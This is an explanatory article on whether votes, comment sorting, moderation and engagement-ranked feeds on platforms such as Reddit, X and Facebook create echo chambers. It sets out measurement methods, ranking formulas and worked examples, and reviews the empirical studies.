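# Echo chamber effects of automated curation, recommendation and summarisation on community platforms

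## What echo chambers are and how they are measured

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly encounter views like their own and rarely encounter rebuttals. Public debate links echo chambers to community platforms such as Reddit, Facebook, X and YouTube, where members create the content and software largely determines who sees it. This automated curation includes removing some posts, ordering the rest, suggesting accounts and groups, and, more recently, summarising long discussions. Critics claim that curation narrows the range of views people encounter and that this narrower range changes what they think, but either claim could be true without the other.

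The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the now-familiar concern about echo chambers in writings from 1999 and 2001. He argued that new media let like-minded people cluster, and that a cluster that hears no opposing view reinforces its members' biases, where a mixed group would moderate them. In 2008 Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella defined an echo chamber as "a bounded, enclosed media space" that can magnify the messages inside it and shield them from rebuttal, a definition many researchers still use. The activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" for his 2011 book of that name, in which he warned that personalised search results and feeds would create "a unique universe of information for each of us".

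A filter bubble forms when personalising software, rather than the user's own choices, narrows what the user is exposed to. An echo chamber can form in any way, including deliberately. Someone who joins only groups that agree with them, for example, may end up in one without any help from an algorithm. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a 2022 literature review, makes the same distinction.

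Software can affect a post at several points before members read it. An automated filter or a volunteer moderator may remove it. If it stays up, other members vote on it or like it, and ranking software combines those reactions with the post's age and data about each reader to set its place in a thread or feed. Often this is engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the reader will click, reply or keep watching. A recommender may also show the post to people who follow neither its author nor its community. Recommenders pick items, accounts or communities for a user by predicting what that user will respond to, using a statistical model fitted to records of what users clicked, liked, shared or lingered over. Finally, a language model may condense the whole discussion into an AI summary, and some readers will see only that. Platforms rely on recommenders to very different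 degrees. TikTok and YouTube build the feed around them, while the Chinese app WeChat mostly shows what a user's contacts have posted, so any narrowing of what users see there comes mainly from their choice of contacts.

### Four things under one name

Writers often use "echo chamber" to mean four things at once: similar people gathering, people seeing a narrower range of content, claims going unchallenged, and opinions changing. These can occur separately.

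People commonly form ties with others like themselves, a tendency that sociologists call homophily, and they did so long before the internet. This does not necessarily narrow what they see overall. The Reuters Institute gives the example of someone who spends time in a very partisan Twitter community, which magnifies one set of messages, but who still encounters opposing ones through Sky News and the local paper on Facebook.

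Communities of like-minded people can also contain rebuttals. In *Who Talks to Whom*, Li and Chen (2026) found that Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, was ideologically homogeneous but had occasional fact-checking and critical replies. They could not tell how much those replies influenced anyone.

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes an "epistemic bubble", where outside voices are merely missing, from an "echo chamber", where members have learned to distrust those voices and can hear the other side without being moved. Only echo chambers, he argues, can explain why some groups, such as climate change deniers and opponents of vaccination, seem to resist clear evidence. He adds that everyone depends on trusting others for most of what they know, so a person who trusts the wrong sources may reason carefully and still go wrong. If Nguyen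 is right, adding more opposing posts to a feed would fix an epistemic bubble but might do little for an echo chamber.

Much of the technical literature leaves this element out. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects the definitions that computer scientists use and restates them in one notation. Its definitions of an echo chamber and a filter bubble do not mention rebuttal. A user is in an echo chamber when they have enough contacts, all of those contacts hold views within a small distance of the user's own, and the feed consists of what those contacts post. A filter bubble exists when a post's chance of appearing depends on how close it is to the user's views and the views in the feed vary little.

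Changed opinion needs a further step, and the same survey offers a simple model of it. Place everyone on a line from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). After each round of reading, the user's position moves some fraction of the way towards the average position of the feed:

new position = old position + η × (feed average − old position)

The fraction η, between 0 and 1, is the user's susceptibility. If η is 0.1, a user at 0.2 whose feed averages 0.6 moves to 0.24. If η is zero, the user stays at 0.2 whatever the feed contains, so narrower or wider exposure has no effect on opinion.

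The popular account of echo chambers relies on effects that the model does not include. If the feed matches the user exactly, the bracket is zero and the user does not move. Wang and colleagues reasonably describe this as entrenchment, but it is not radicalisation. The equation would need an addition to produce Sunstein's result, in which like-minded company pushes people further out than they began. Because η cannot fall below zero, opposing content can only pull the user closer. The model therefore cannot represent an effect suggested by 2018 American research, cited by the Reuters Institute, in which cross-cutting exposure (exposure to people or sources on the other side of a divide) can polarise partisans further.

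Polarisation of opinion can be ideological, meaning disagreement over issues, or affective, meaning dislike of the opposing side. According to the Reuters Institute, ideological polarisation has declined over the long run in many countries, while affective polarisation has risen in some, clearly so in the United States. A feed could make readers despise people who disagree with them about tax policy without changing their own views on it.

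### Three measures

The most direct measure of exposure is the share of cross-cutting content in a feed, which is the number of posts from the other side divided by the number of posts the user saw. A user who saw 40 political posts, 6 of them from the other side, has a ratio of 6/40, or 0.15. Some researchers report the complement, 0.85, and call it exposure bias.

The ratio depends on which posts are counted in the denominator. If the same person also scrolled past 160 posts about football and cooking, the ratio over the whole feed drops to 0.03, though their political reading has not changed. The ratio also has to be compared with a baseline. A ratio of 0.15 suggests strong filtering if half of all the political posts on the platform come from the other side, and none if 15% do.

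A second family of measures compares a user's leaning with that of their contacts. The External–Internal index is (E − I) / (E + I), where E is the number of contacts whose leaning differs from the user's and I is the number who share it. It runs from −1, when all contacts share the user's leaning, to +1, when none do. A user with 40 contacts from their own side and 10 from the other scores (10 − 40) / 50 = −0.6.

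The make-up of the community can distort this measure too. In a forum where 90% of members hold one view, a member of that majority who chose contacts at random would score about −0.8 without any preference for people who share their view. The assortativity coefficient corrects for this by measuring the correlation between the leanings of the two people connected by each tie, after subtracting what random pairing would produce. The forum with random contacts scores zero. A forum with two camps of equal size and equal activity, and 90% of ties inside the camps, scores 0.8.

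For the variety of viewpoints in a list, researchers borrow entropy from information theory. Take each viewpoint's share of the list, multiply it by the logarithm of that share, add up the products and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ p log p

Suppose a thread about a new cycle lane contains four positions, and the top ten comments divide 7, 1, 1 and 1 among them. The entropy, using base-2 logarithms, is about 1.36 bits. An even split would give the maximum of 2 bits, and ten comments with the same position would give zero. Dividing the entropy by its maximum gives a score between 0 and 1, here 0.68, so that lists with different numbers of positions can be compared.

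Entropy is most informative when used to compare what users see with what is available. If the whole thread of several hundred comments has an entropy near 2 and the visible top ten only 1.36, something has narrowed the selection. Wang and colleagues, who write the formula for topics, suggest this comparison and note that a gap may come from the ranking, the users' own choices or both. Entropy doesn't measure how far apart the positions are, so a list divided evenly among four shades of one opinion gets the maximum score. It also doesn't show which position is the most common.

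All three measure what users are exposed to or whom they associate with, and none measures whether anyone changed their mind. A post from the other side counts as cross-cutting whether it argues, informs or insults.

### Why the studies disagree

Researchers have applied these measures for more than a decade and still disagree on whether echo chambers are common. In *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 129 studies and traced much of the disagreement to method. Studies of homophily and studies using computational social science methods often support the echo chamber hypothesis. Studies of the content people encounter and surveys of their wider media use tend to challenge it. Differences in definition, platform and country explain some of the remaining disagreement. The literature focuses heavily on the United States and includes little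 on instant messaging or short video.

The same debate can look like two isolated camps or a lively exchange, depending on which interactions are measured. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, gathered roughly 430,000 tweets from 2017 to 2019 about Zwarte Piet, a figure in the Dutch Sinterklaas celebration whom white performers play in blackface. When they linked users by retweets, only 3.5% of the ties were between supporters and opponents of the custom, compared with 64.5% when they linked users by mentions.

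They then trained a classifier to sort the interactions into friendly and hostile. Of the relations that crossed the divide, 81.6% were negative, while 96.6% of those within a camp were positive. People on each side knew about the other and put a good deal of effort into attacking it. The researchers conclude that conflict is more central to polarisation than isolation is. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one unusually bitter dispute on one platform, and the data cover only people who wrote or retweeted something, not those who only read. But the finding undermines any study that treats a mention as a sign of friendly contact between camps. It also fits Nguyen's account rather well, since people who make hostile mentions bring in outside voices to discredit them.

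*Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement* (Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan, 2026) studies people who read posts without liking or sharing them. Outside researchers can usually see what people like and share but not what they read, so they often infer reading from likes and shares. To measure reading separately, Barrie and colleagues built an imitation social media site and ran one study on it in Britain and three in the United States. Each participant had 120 seconds with a feed of 100 or 120 real posts by politicians, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, in random order. The site cut each post off after about 100 characters. A click on "Read more" counted as attention, and a like or a share counted as engagement.

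Ideology only weakly predicted which posts participants opened. For a participant one standard deviation further to the right, the odds of opening a right-leaning post rather than a left-leaning one were about 8% higher. The odds of liking or sharing one nearly doubled, and they more than tripled in the American sample that matched the population most closely. A researcher who had only the likes and shares would have concluded that participants read a much narrower range of posts than they did. Barrie and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may be smaller on real platforms, where familiar account names and pictures make it easier to recognise a post's politics and skip it. Still, much of the evidence for echo chambers consists of likes, shares and retweets, and it probably overstates how little people see of the other side.

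Estimates fall further when studies cover everything a person reads rather than a single platform. The Reuters Institute argues that data from one platform cannot establish an echo chamber, because nobody uses only one platform. Studies of people's whole news diet estimate that 6% to 8% of the British public are in politically partisan online news echo chambers. In a seven-country survey, around 5% of people in most countries used only news sources with the same political leaning, and only the United States exceeded 10%. In web tracking during the 2019 British election, the figures were 2% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters. In all seven surveyed countries, people who did not regularly read any online news far outnumbered those in partisan echo chambers.

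The review found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. People who reach news through search engines and social media tend to use slightly more sources, and slightly more varied ones, than they would seek out on their own. A search may turn up an unfamiliar outlet, and someone who opens Facebook to see family photographs may come across an article. These increases are from a low baseline, since the median Briton uses one online news source a week.

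This is good evidence against the idea that people each live in a separate world of information, but it bears less directly on community platforms. The studies mostly count news outlets, and a person who reads a balanced mix of outlets may still spend every evening in a forum where only one side's views appear. Someone who reads no news may get all their political information from such a forum. Web tracking also struggles to capture what happens inside apps. Finally, the studies compare people who use platforms for news with people who do so less, whereas Pariser's claim was about the effect of personalised ranking compared with other kinds of ranking. Testing that claim requires changing the ranking and measuring the effect.

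Even for news, the result depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues cite web-scale tracking in which social media and search increased the ideological distance between people's news exposure. This can happen even when each person's news becomes more varied. Suppose two people each read one centrist paper, and social media then brings one of them eight left-wing articles and two right-wing ones, and the other the reverse. Both now see a wider range of news than before, but their overall exposure is further apart.

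National differences matter for similar reasons. Widely used public broadcasters such as the BBC give people of all parties something in common, which helps to explain the low British figures. The measures are also harder to apply in some countries than in others. "The other side" is easy to identify in a two-party country, but in a parliament of fifteen parties, a researcher has to decide which of the other fourteen count as opposed to a given party, and the cross-cutting ratio depends on that decision.

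Diaz Ruiz (2026), in *Echo chamber dynamics on social media*, takes the mixed findings as a sign that the echo chamber hypothesis is not a single testable claim. He proposes studying a process with three stages instead. In ignition, provocative content sets off an insular community; in amplification, algorithms and networks of users speed its spread; and in stabilisation, institutions make the narrative normal for a broader audience. He also separates the effects of the medium itself from deliberate interference by outsiders. The framework is theoretical, and it shifts the subject somewhat, because a narrative spreading beyond a community is a different concern from people inside that community hearing too few views. His criticism of the hypothesis is easier to accept than the process he proposes to study in its place. Whether echo chambers exist has no general answer, but researchers can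 count whether a given way of sorting comments shows readers fewer of the positions that people in the thread took.

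## Votes, comment sorting and automated removal

A community can hide a minority view without any personalising software. Members vote on comments, software ranks the comments by those votes, and every reader sees the same ranking. In a thread of several hundred comments, most readers will never reach the ones near the bottom. Reddit is the best-documented case because it kept most of its code public until 2017, and outsiders copied and analysed the sorting code.

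### Reddit's published formulas

Reddit ordered posts by a score it called "hot". A copy of Reddit's own database code, with a copyright notice that runs to 2014, computes it as

hot = s × log₁₀(max(|U − D|, 1)) + t / 45,000

where U and D are the post's upvotes and downvotes, and s is +1 if upvotes lead, −1 if downvotes lead and 0 if they tie. The time t is the number of seconds between a fixed moment in December 2005 and the moment the author submitted the post, so newer posts simply start with higher scores. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, an older post needs ten times the net votes of a newer one for every 12.5 hours between them, as MIT Open Learning explains in its notes on a discussion site that used the same code. The logarithm gives early votes the most weight. The first ten net votes raise a post as much as the next ninety.

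Only the difference between upvotes and downvotes enters the formula. A post with 1,000 upvotes and 900 downvotes scores the same as one with 100 upvotes and no downvotes, so a post that nearly half of a large community dislikes can appear at the top of the page. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, called this a strong bias towards heavily voted items and proposed accounting for the proportion of positive votes.

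Having more downvotes than upvotes lowers a post's ranking, and a net score of −40 lowers it as much as 20 extra hours of age would. An earlier version of the code, which Coderwall reproduces, penalised these posts much more heavily. It multiplied the time term, instead of the logarithm, by the sign of the score, so a single net downvote put a brand-new post below every post with a positive score, however old. A couple of hostile early readers could push a post far down the ranking before anyone else voted on it.

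For comments, sorting by net votes has a different drawback. *New “Best” comment sorting system*, an announcement on the discussion site LessWrong, explains that it favours early comments, because people see those first. In October 2009 Reddit introduced a comment sort called "best" to deal with this. It treats the votes so far as a sample of how all readers would vote, and ranks each comment by a cautious estimate of the share who would vote it up. The estimate is the lower bound of the Wilson confidence interval, a method that Miller, in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, recommends for such lists:

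lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of votes that are upvotes, n is the number of votes and z sets the degree of caution, with 1.96 giving the usual 95% interval. The cartoonist Randall Munroe, quoted in Stack Overflow's *alternate sorting orders* (2009), introduced the method to Reddit's users with an example. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote may rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, although its net score is lower, at 9 compared with 20. The formula gives 0.62 for the first and 0.54 for the second. A comment with one upvote and no downvotes gets only 0.21, because a single vote is weak evidence.

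Reddit's confidence sort was less cautious than the textbook version. *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (amix, 2016) uses a z of about 1.28, which corresponds to an 80% interval and lets comments with few votes rise sooner.

### A community split 70 to 30

Suppose a community of 100 members is split 70 to 30 on a question, and everyone reads every comment, upvotes their own side and downvotes the other. Each majority comment then has a net score of +40 (70 upvotes and 30 downvotes), and each minority comment has −40. The Wilson lower bounds are about 0.60 and 0.22 with z at 1.96, or 0.64 and 0.24 with Reddit's own value of z. If the page shows ten comments before the reader has to click for more, and the majority has written at least ten, all ten come from the majority, whether comments are ranked by net votes or by the Wilson bound with either value of z.

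A random draw of ten comments from a thread with the same 70–30 split would include three from the minority on average. The entropy of viewpoints is 0.88 bits across the whole thread but zero in the visible part, where every comment comes from the same side. Nobody removed any comments, and the software uses no information about individual readers.

The size of the majority hardly matters. With a split of 51 to 49, the lower bounds are 0.41 and 0.39, and all ten visible places still go to the larger side. This kind of sorting also ranks minority comments very low. With Reddit's value of z, a comment with one upvote and no other votes scores 0.38, which puts it above a minority comment that 30 people liked.

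Real voters are less tribal than this, and the result depends on how much less. Much of the damage in the example comes from downvotes. If members upvoted their own side but never downvoted the other, majority comments would still lead once everyone had voted (0.95 against 0.89). But a minority comment with 30 upvotes would outrank any majority comment that had only 20 so far, so some minority comments would be visible at any given time.

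People may also vote on quality, upvoting good comments and downvoting poor ones regardless of side. If half the members of each camp do this and the other half still vote by agreement, a good majority comment gets 85 upvotes out of 100, a good minority comment 65, a poor majority comment 35 and a poor minority comment 15. In a thread with 14 majority comments and 6 minority comments, half of each good, the top ten consists of seven good majority comments and three good minority ones, which is almost exactly the community's own split.

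In a thread of 200 comments with the same proportions, there are 70 good majority comments, and they fill all ten places again. A modest tendency to vote by agreement is harmless in a short thread but can exclude the minority from the visible part of a long one. Quality comes in more than two grades, so an outstanding minority comment could still reach the top ten, but it has to be better than the majority comments around it to get the same place. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, also warn that popularity ranking can overrepresent majority views, and report that Reddit's AI search then favours the comments that are already visible.

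According to *What Is Reddit?*, Reddit's alternative "controversial" sort puts posts with many upvotes and many downvotes at the top. In the 70–30 community, the two sides' comments would tie on that basis, since each has 70 votes one way and 30 the other. However, readers have to choose this sort themselves.

It is harder to say how closely actual communities resemble the example. Gaudette and colleagues (2021) studied r/The_Donald, a large pro-Trump community that Reddit banned in 2020, and found "a complete absence of dissenting views among the most visible content" (quoted in *Reddit Platform Project 5*, a 2026 student paper). They attributed this to the voting algorithm. However, the community's moderators also banned people who opposed Trump, so the same result could have occurred without voting. The case is extreme, and the bans make it hard to separate the effect of votes from the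 effect of removal.

### How early votes affect later ones

The example assumes that members vote independently of each other. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether they do. Over five months they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments on a social news site to three groups. They gave 4,049 an immediate artificial upvote and 1,942 an immediate artificial downvote, and left the rest alone. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups had to come from the artificial vote and not from the quality of the comments.

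The first person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untouched one. The final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. An artificial downvote also drew further downvotes, but other readers compensated by voting the comment up, and its final rating did not fall significantly. The upward herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

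In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2017), Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger reported that a random upvote on Reddit raised the final score of posts by about 11% on average but had no measurable effect on comments. A random downvote lowered the final score of posts by about 5% and that of comments by about 37%. Unlike Muchnik and colleagues, they saw no sign of readers compensating for downvotes. One possible reason is that votes on Reddit also change an item's position, so a comment with an early downvote drops down the thread, where fewer people will see it and upvote it.

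These experiments assigned votes regardless of what a comment said, so they show what happens after a downvote, but not whether majorities vote down minorities. In the 70–30 community, the first vote on a minority comment has a 70% chance of being a downvote. If Reddit comments behave as Glenski and Weninger found, many minority comments will end up lower than the full community would have ranked them, and the 30 members who would have voted them up may never see them.

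The "best" sort can correct its mistake when it ranks a comment too high, because the comment quickly collects more votes, as Munroe expected. But a comment ranked too low gets few readers and few votes, so the error can last. Single Lunch's blog post *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) makes this complaint. In *about ranking* (2019), the developers of Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, wrote that new comments "pool at the bottom of the thread", which turns each discussion into a race to comment early. Late comments don't necessarily dissent, but they may include rebuttals, which have to come after whatever they rebut.

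Position affects whole posts in a similar way. Chan, Choi and colleagues, in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular, a Reddit-wide feed ordered the same way for all users, every two minutes for about 11 months in 2022 and 2023. They then followed a random sample of 10,000 posts from 694 communities. To estimate the effect of position, they matched moments when a post moved up with moments when a similar post did not. Moving up at least one place increased comments over the next two minutes by about 8%, and moving up at least five places increased them by about 10%. In turn, getting more than 11 comments within ten minutes raised a post's odds of climbing by about 11% and cut its odds of falling by about 12%.

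Each step is small, but a typical post stayed in the top 100 for six hours, long enough for many steps. The researchers could not randomise anything, so some unmeasured difference between the matched posts, such as breaking news, may account for part of the effect. They also did not examine viewpoints. In their data, the median post on the feed had 93% upvotes, so divisive posts seldom got there, although many popular Reddit posts are jokes and pictures that nobody has much reason to oppose.

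### Sorting on Reddit today

Nobody outside Reddit knows its current ranking formulas. Reddit still tells users that voting "raises or lowers a post's visibility". Chan and colleagues infer that r/popular ranks posts by recency, the rate of new comments, the vote score and some measure of quality. Sherwood News' *reddit is quietly changing the way its homepage works* reports that Reddit obscures vote numbers to deter manipulation, which makes it harder for outsiders to infer the formulas from the order of posts.

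Reddit has been moving away from showing everyone posts in the same order. The home feed has a "Best" sort, separate from the comment sort of that name. It once relied on votes, the age of posts and the time a user spent in a community, but Social Media Today reports that Reddit switched it to machine learning that personalises the list. In December 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said r/popular would stop being a default feed because it mainly reflected the tastes of the most active users (The Express Tribune, *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds*, 2025). In October 2026 Reddit announced a "For You" feed of recommendations and a separate "Following" tab for the communities a user has joined (Bell, *Reddit is adding a 'for you' feed for recommendations*, 2026).

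Huffman's objection to r/popular is close to the problem in the 70–30 example, with the heaviest voters as the majority. Personalisation may reduce this problem, since members of the minority could see a different order from everyone else. But it would do more to help them find each other than to bring their arguments to the majority.

These changes mostly affect which posts reach the home page, but comment threads may be changing too. Reddit's job advertisement *Machine Learning Engineer* describes work to personalise both posts and comments for each user, though it does not specify how much of this is in operation. Facebook already personalises comments, ordering them partly by their popularity among all viewers and partly by the reader's own activity, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*.

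### Removal by moderators and software

Readers can still find a comment at the bottom of a thread if they scroll far enough, but they can't see one that has been removed. Reddit's volunteer moderators write and enforce their own community rules and carry out most moderation, according to the company's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*, a filing to the state of California. Reddit's staff enforce sitewide policy using automated detection, manual review and user reports. Members wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, according to *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, a post by ailewu of Reddit's safety policy team. Moderators could not read that many, so they rely on software.

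The oldest common tool is Automod, which looks for words, phrases or patterns that moderators specify. Some communities also require a minimum of karma, a member's running score from votes on what they write, before they allow someone to post. Reddit describes this as a defence against spam, but it can also exclude dissenters. A dissenter whose comments keep attracting downvotes loses karma and may drop below the threshold, which would stop them from commenting unless they earn enough elsewhere on the site. The 70–30 community could shut out its minority in this way without anyone intending it.

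A classifier is a statistical model that gives each comment a score, such as the probability that people would call it toxic, and the software removes or flags everything above a cutoff. Its mistakes can affect some groups more than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. If people who write in a dialect also tend to hold a particular view, a filter with this fault will remove comments expressing that view more often.

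*Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes Rules Hub, a new Reddit tool that uses language models to judge whether a post or comment violates the intent of a community's rule. Moderators decide whether the tool reports a suspected violation, filters it or removes it without human review. They can test a rule on old posts first and check logs of why the tool acted. After tests in more than 700 communities, Reddit made the tool available to new communities in August 2026, but said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated ones. The Next Web (2026) reports that Rules Hub and related filters will eventually take over Automod's enforcement work.

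A keyword filter is crude, but it treats a slur the same way no matter who writes it. A rule against "bad-faith arguments" leaves much more to interpretation, and a language model applying it at scale could label unpopular arguments as bad faith more often than popular ones. It is unclear whether Rules Hub does this. Moderators could test it by running a rule over old comments and comparing removal rates for equally civil comments from each side.

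The evidence on human moderators is better. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues analysed 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large Reddit communities. Most of the kinds of comment that communities widely rejected were abusive, such as slurs and personal attacks, but some were political views for or against Donald Trump, depending on the community. Justin Huang, Jangwon Choi and Yuqin Wan studied bias more directly in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (2024), and found that Reddit moderators were more likely to remove comments whose political leaning opposed their own.

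A higher removal rate for one side does not prove bias, because the two sides may break the rules at different rates. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users for *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024). Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag during the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as accounts that had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when groups made up only of Republicans judged the sites' quality. A politically neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced a large gap in suspensions.

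Civility rules in a community may have a similar effect. Most exchanges across the divide in the Dutch Zwarte Piet dispute were hostile, and if visitors from the other side arrive mainly to attack, an even-handed moderator will remove more of their comments. A convincing test of bias has to compare equally rude comments, which is difficult when moderators have deleted the text and when judgements of rudeness may depend on politics. The finding by Huang and colleagues is reason to believe that some moderators do filter by viewpoint, but it does not show how much of the overall gap in removals this explains.

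Removal can also protect minority views. Dissenters are likely targets in a community that disagrees with them, and abuse can silence them as effectively as a ban. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 27% of Americans said they had decided not to post something online after seeing others harassed. J. Nathan Matias found in *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online discussions* (2019) that displaying the rules at the top of threads on r/science, a Reddit community for discussing research, raised the number of newcomers who commented by about 70% on average and made newcomers more likely to comply. The experiment tested announcing rules, not removing comments, and newcomers are not necessarily dissenters, but the result suggests that visible enforcement need not reduce participation.

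Whether moderation leaves a thread with more or fewer minority comments will vary between communities. If moderators wrongly remove one minority comment in ten, but unchecked abuse would have driven away three dissenters in ten, moderation leaves more. Removal logs can provide a rough estimate of how often moderators wrongly remove minority comments. It is much harder to estimate how many dissenters abuse would drive away, because people who leave or never speak up do not appear in the logs.

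## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

In the 70–30 community, votes put the majority's comments at the top for everyone. In a personalised feed, software predicts how each user will react to each post and ranks the posts separately for each user. Members of the minority could therefore see mostly posts they agree with, or mostly posts that make them want to argue. Which they see depends a good deal on the reactions the platform counts.

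### From thousands of posts to a few dozen

X is the best-documented case because it published parts of its ranking code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and much more in 2026. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. X describes two main sources: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from the rest of the platform that a retrieval model predicts the user will respond to. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes a first filter that removes duplicates, most posts older than 48 hours, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

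For each remaining post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of reaction i, and wᵢ is the weight the platform gives that reaction. The formula has no term for political leaning, so leaning affects the ranking only through the probabilities.

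In 2023 Twitter gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. Suppose one user's candidates include a pleasant post from a friend, with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, and a provocative post from a stranger, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. Counting only these two reactions, the scores are

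friend: (0.5 × 0.10) + (13.5 × 0.005) ≈ 0.12

stranger: (0.5 × 0.04) + (13.5 × 0.03) ≈ 0.43

The provocative post scores much higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If a reply had a weight of 1.2, the two posts would score the same.

CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis from New York University, values a reply at 27 retweets and a like at half a retweet, which makes a reply worth 54 likes instead of 27. The figures may differ because Twitter changed the number. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that the company had already revised the file once since releasing it. He also points out that the formula weighted negative feedback heavily, which the example leaves out.

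What a feed shows can depend on which reactions it is ranked by. Barrie and colleagues found a gap between what people like and what they open, so ranking by likes should favour a user's own side more than ranking by opens would. Ranking by replies may favour the other side, since people reply to argue as well as to agree.

### The code X published in 2026

In August 2026 X published the weights it was using, and Antipov lists the main ones:

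| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the probability of each reaction, not the number of reactions, so the users who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. According to X's notes, the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. A reaction that rare needs a large weight to influence the score.

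With these weights the friend's post scores about 0.08 and the stranger's 0.17, so the provocative post still ranks higher, though by less. The negative weights could easily reverse this, since the two would tie if the user were just 0.22 percentage points more likely to press "not interested" on the stranger's post. Whether this formula favours infuriating posts therefore depends on how often the people who argue with them also press "not interested".

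JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the code, describes how the software adjusts the scores before it chooses the final list. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps about 44%, and later ones fall towards a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The software may raise one low-exposure post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. Another step then favours posts that are unlike each other.

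That last step is the main place where the software could balance viewpoints, because the ranking model scores each post separately and cannot lower a post's score when the feed already contains nine like it. However, posts can differ in topic and still share a viewpoint, so a feed that covers taxes, immigration and schools may still come entirely from one party.

X selects 50 posts and shows 35, which leaves room for a final filter to remove some for safety reasons. This filter applies 26 more checks to posts from accounts the user does not follow, so a post a classifier wrongly marks as spam may still reach the author's followers but not other users. Together with the 25% discount, these checks favour accounts users already follow.

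The newest release dates from early December 2026. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a set of AI-assisted notes on the code by an X user, Mick, reports that the weight of a like has risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" has moved to −55.72. Although the penalty is larger than in August, it has shrunk slightly relative to a like, from about 86 to 79 times the weight of a like. Only the ratios matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order of posts unchanged.

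X has also introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. As X describes it, a post labelled as fishing for replies gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this is in force, because one of the switches is not in the public code. The label may miss much of what makes people angry, because a politician can infuriate opponents without asking anyone to reply.

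Published code is limited evidence of what people see, so researchers still have to examine real feeds. Narayanan explained in 2023 that Twitter's models learn how to rank posts from users' behaviour, and that the company could not release those models or the data without violating privacy. The 2026 release includes the code that trains X's ranking model, with synthetic data for experiments.

### Cross-cutting news on Facebook

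In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Facebook researchers Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic compared the news stories shared by the friends of 10.1 million American users with the stories that appeared in those users' feeds and the stories they clicked on. According to Koley and Digrajkar's *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025), ranking reduced cross-cutting exposure by 5–8%. Users' own choices reduced it by more.

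This effect is small. If 30 of every 100 political stories that friends shared came from the other side, an 8% reduction would leave about 28. But the comparison starts from what friends shared, so it does not count the narrowing that comes from having like-minded friends. It also leaves out recommended posts from strangers, which now make up part of many feeds.

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election to measure how far conservative and liberal audiences for political news separated. Separation was already high in the news that could have appeared in users' feeds. It was higher in the news that did appear, and higher still in the news users engaged with. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an almost entirely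 conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent.

The two results are compatible. The earlier one is about how much ranking changes an individual's exposure, and a small change to an already divided supply can leave audiences seeing very different content. Neither study cleanly separates the software's effect from the user's, because Facebook's predictions rely on what people clicked before. If a conservative never opens liberal articles, Facebook will show them fewer, and the researchers will count part of that reduction as an effect of ranking.

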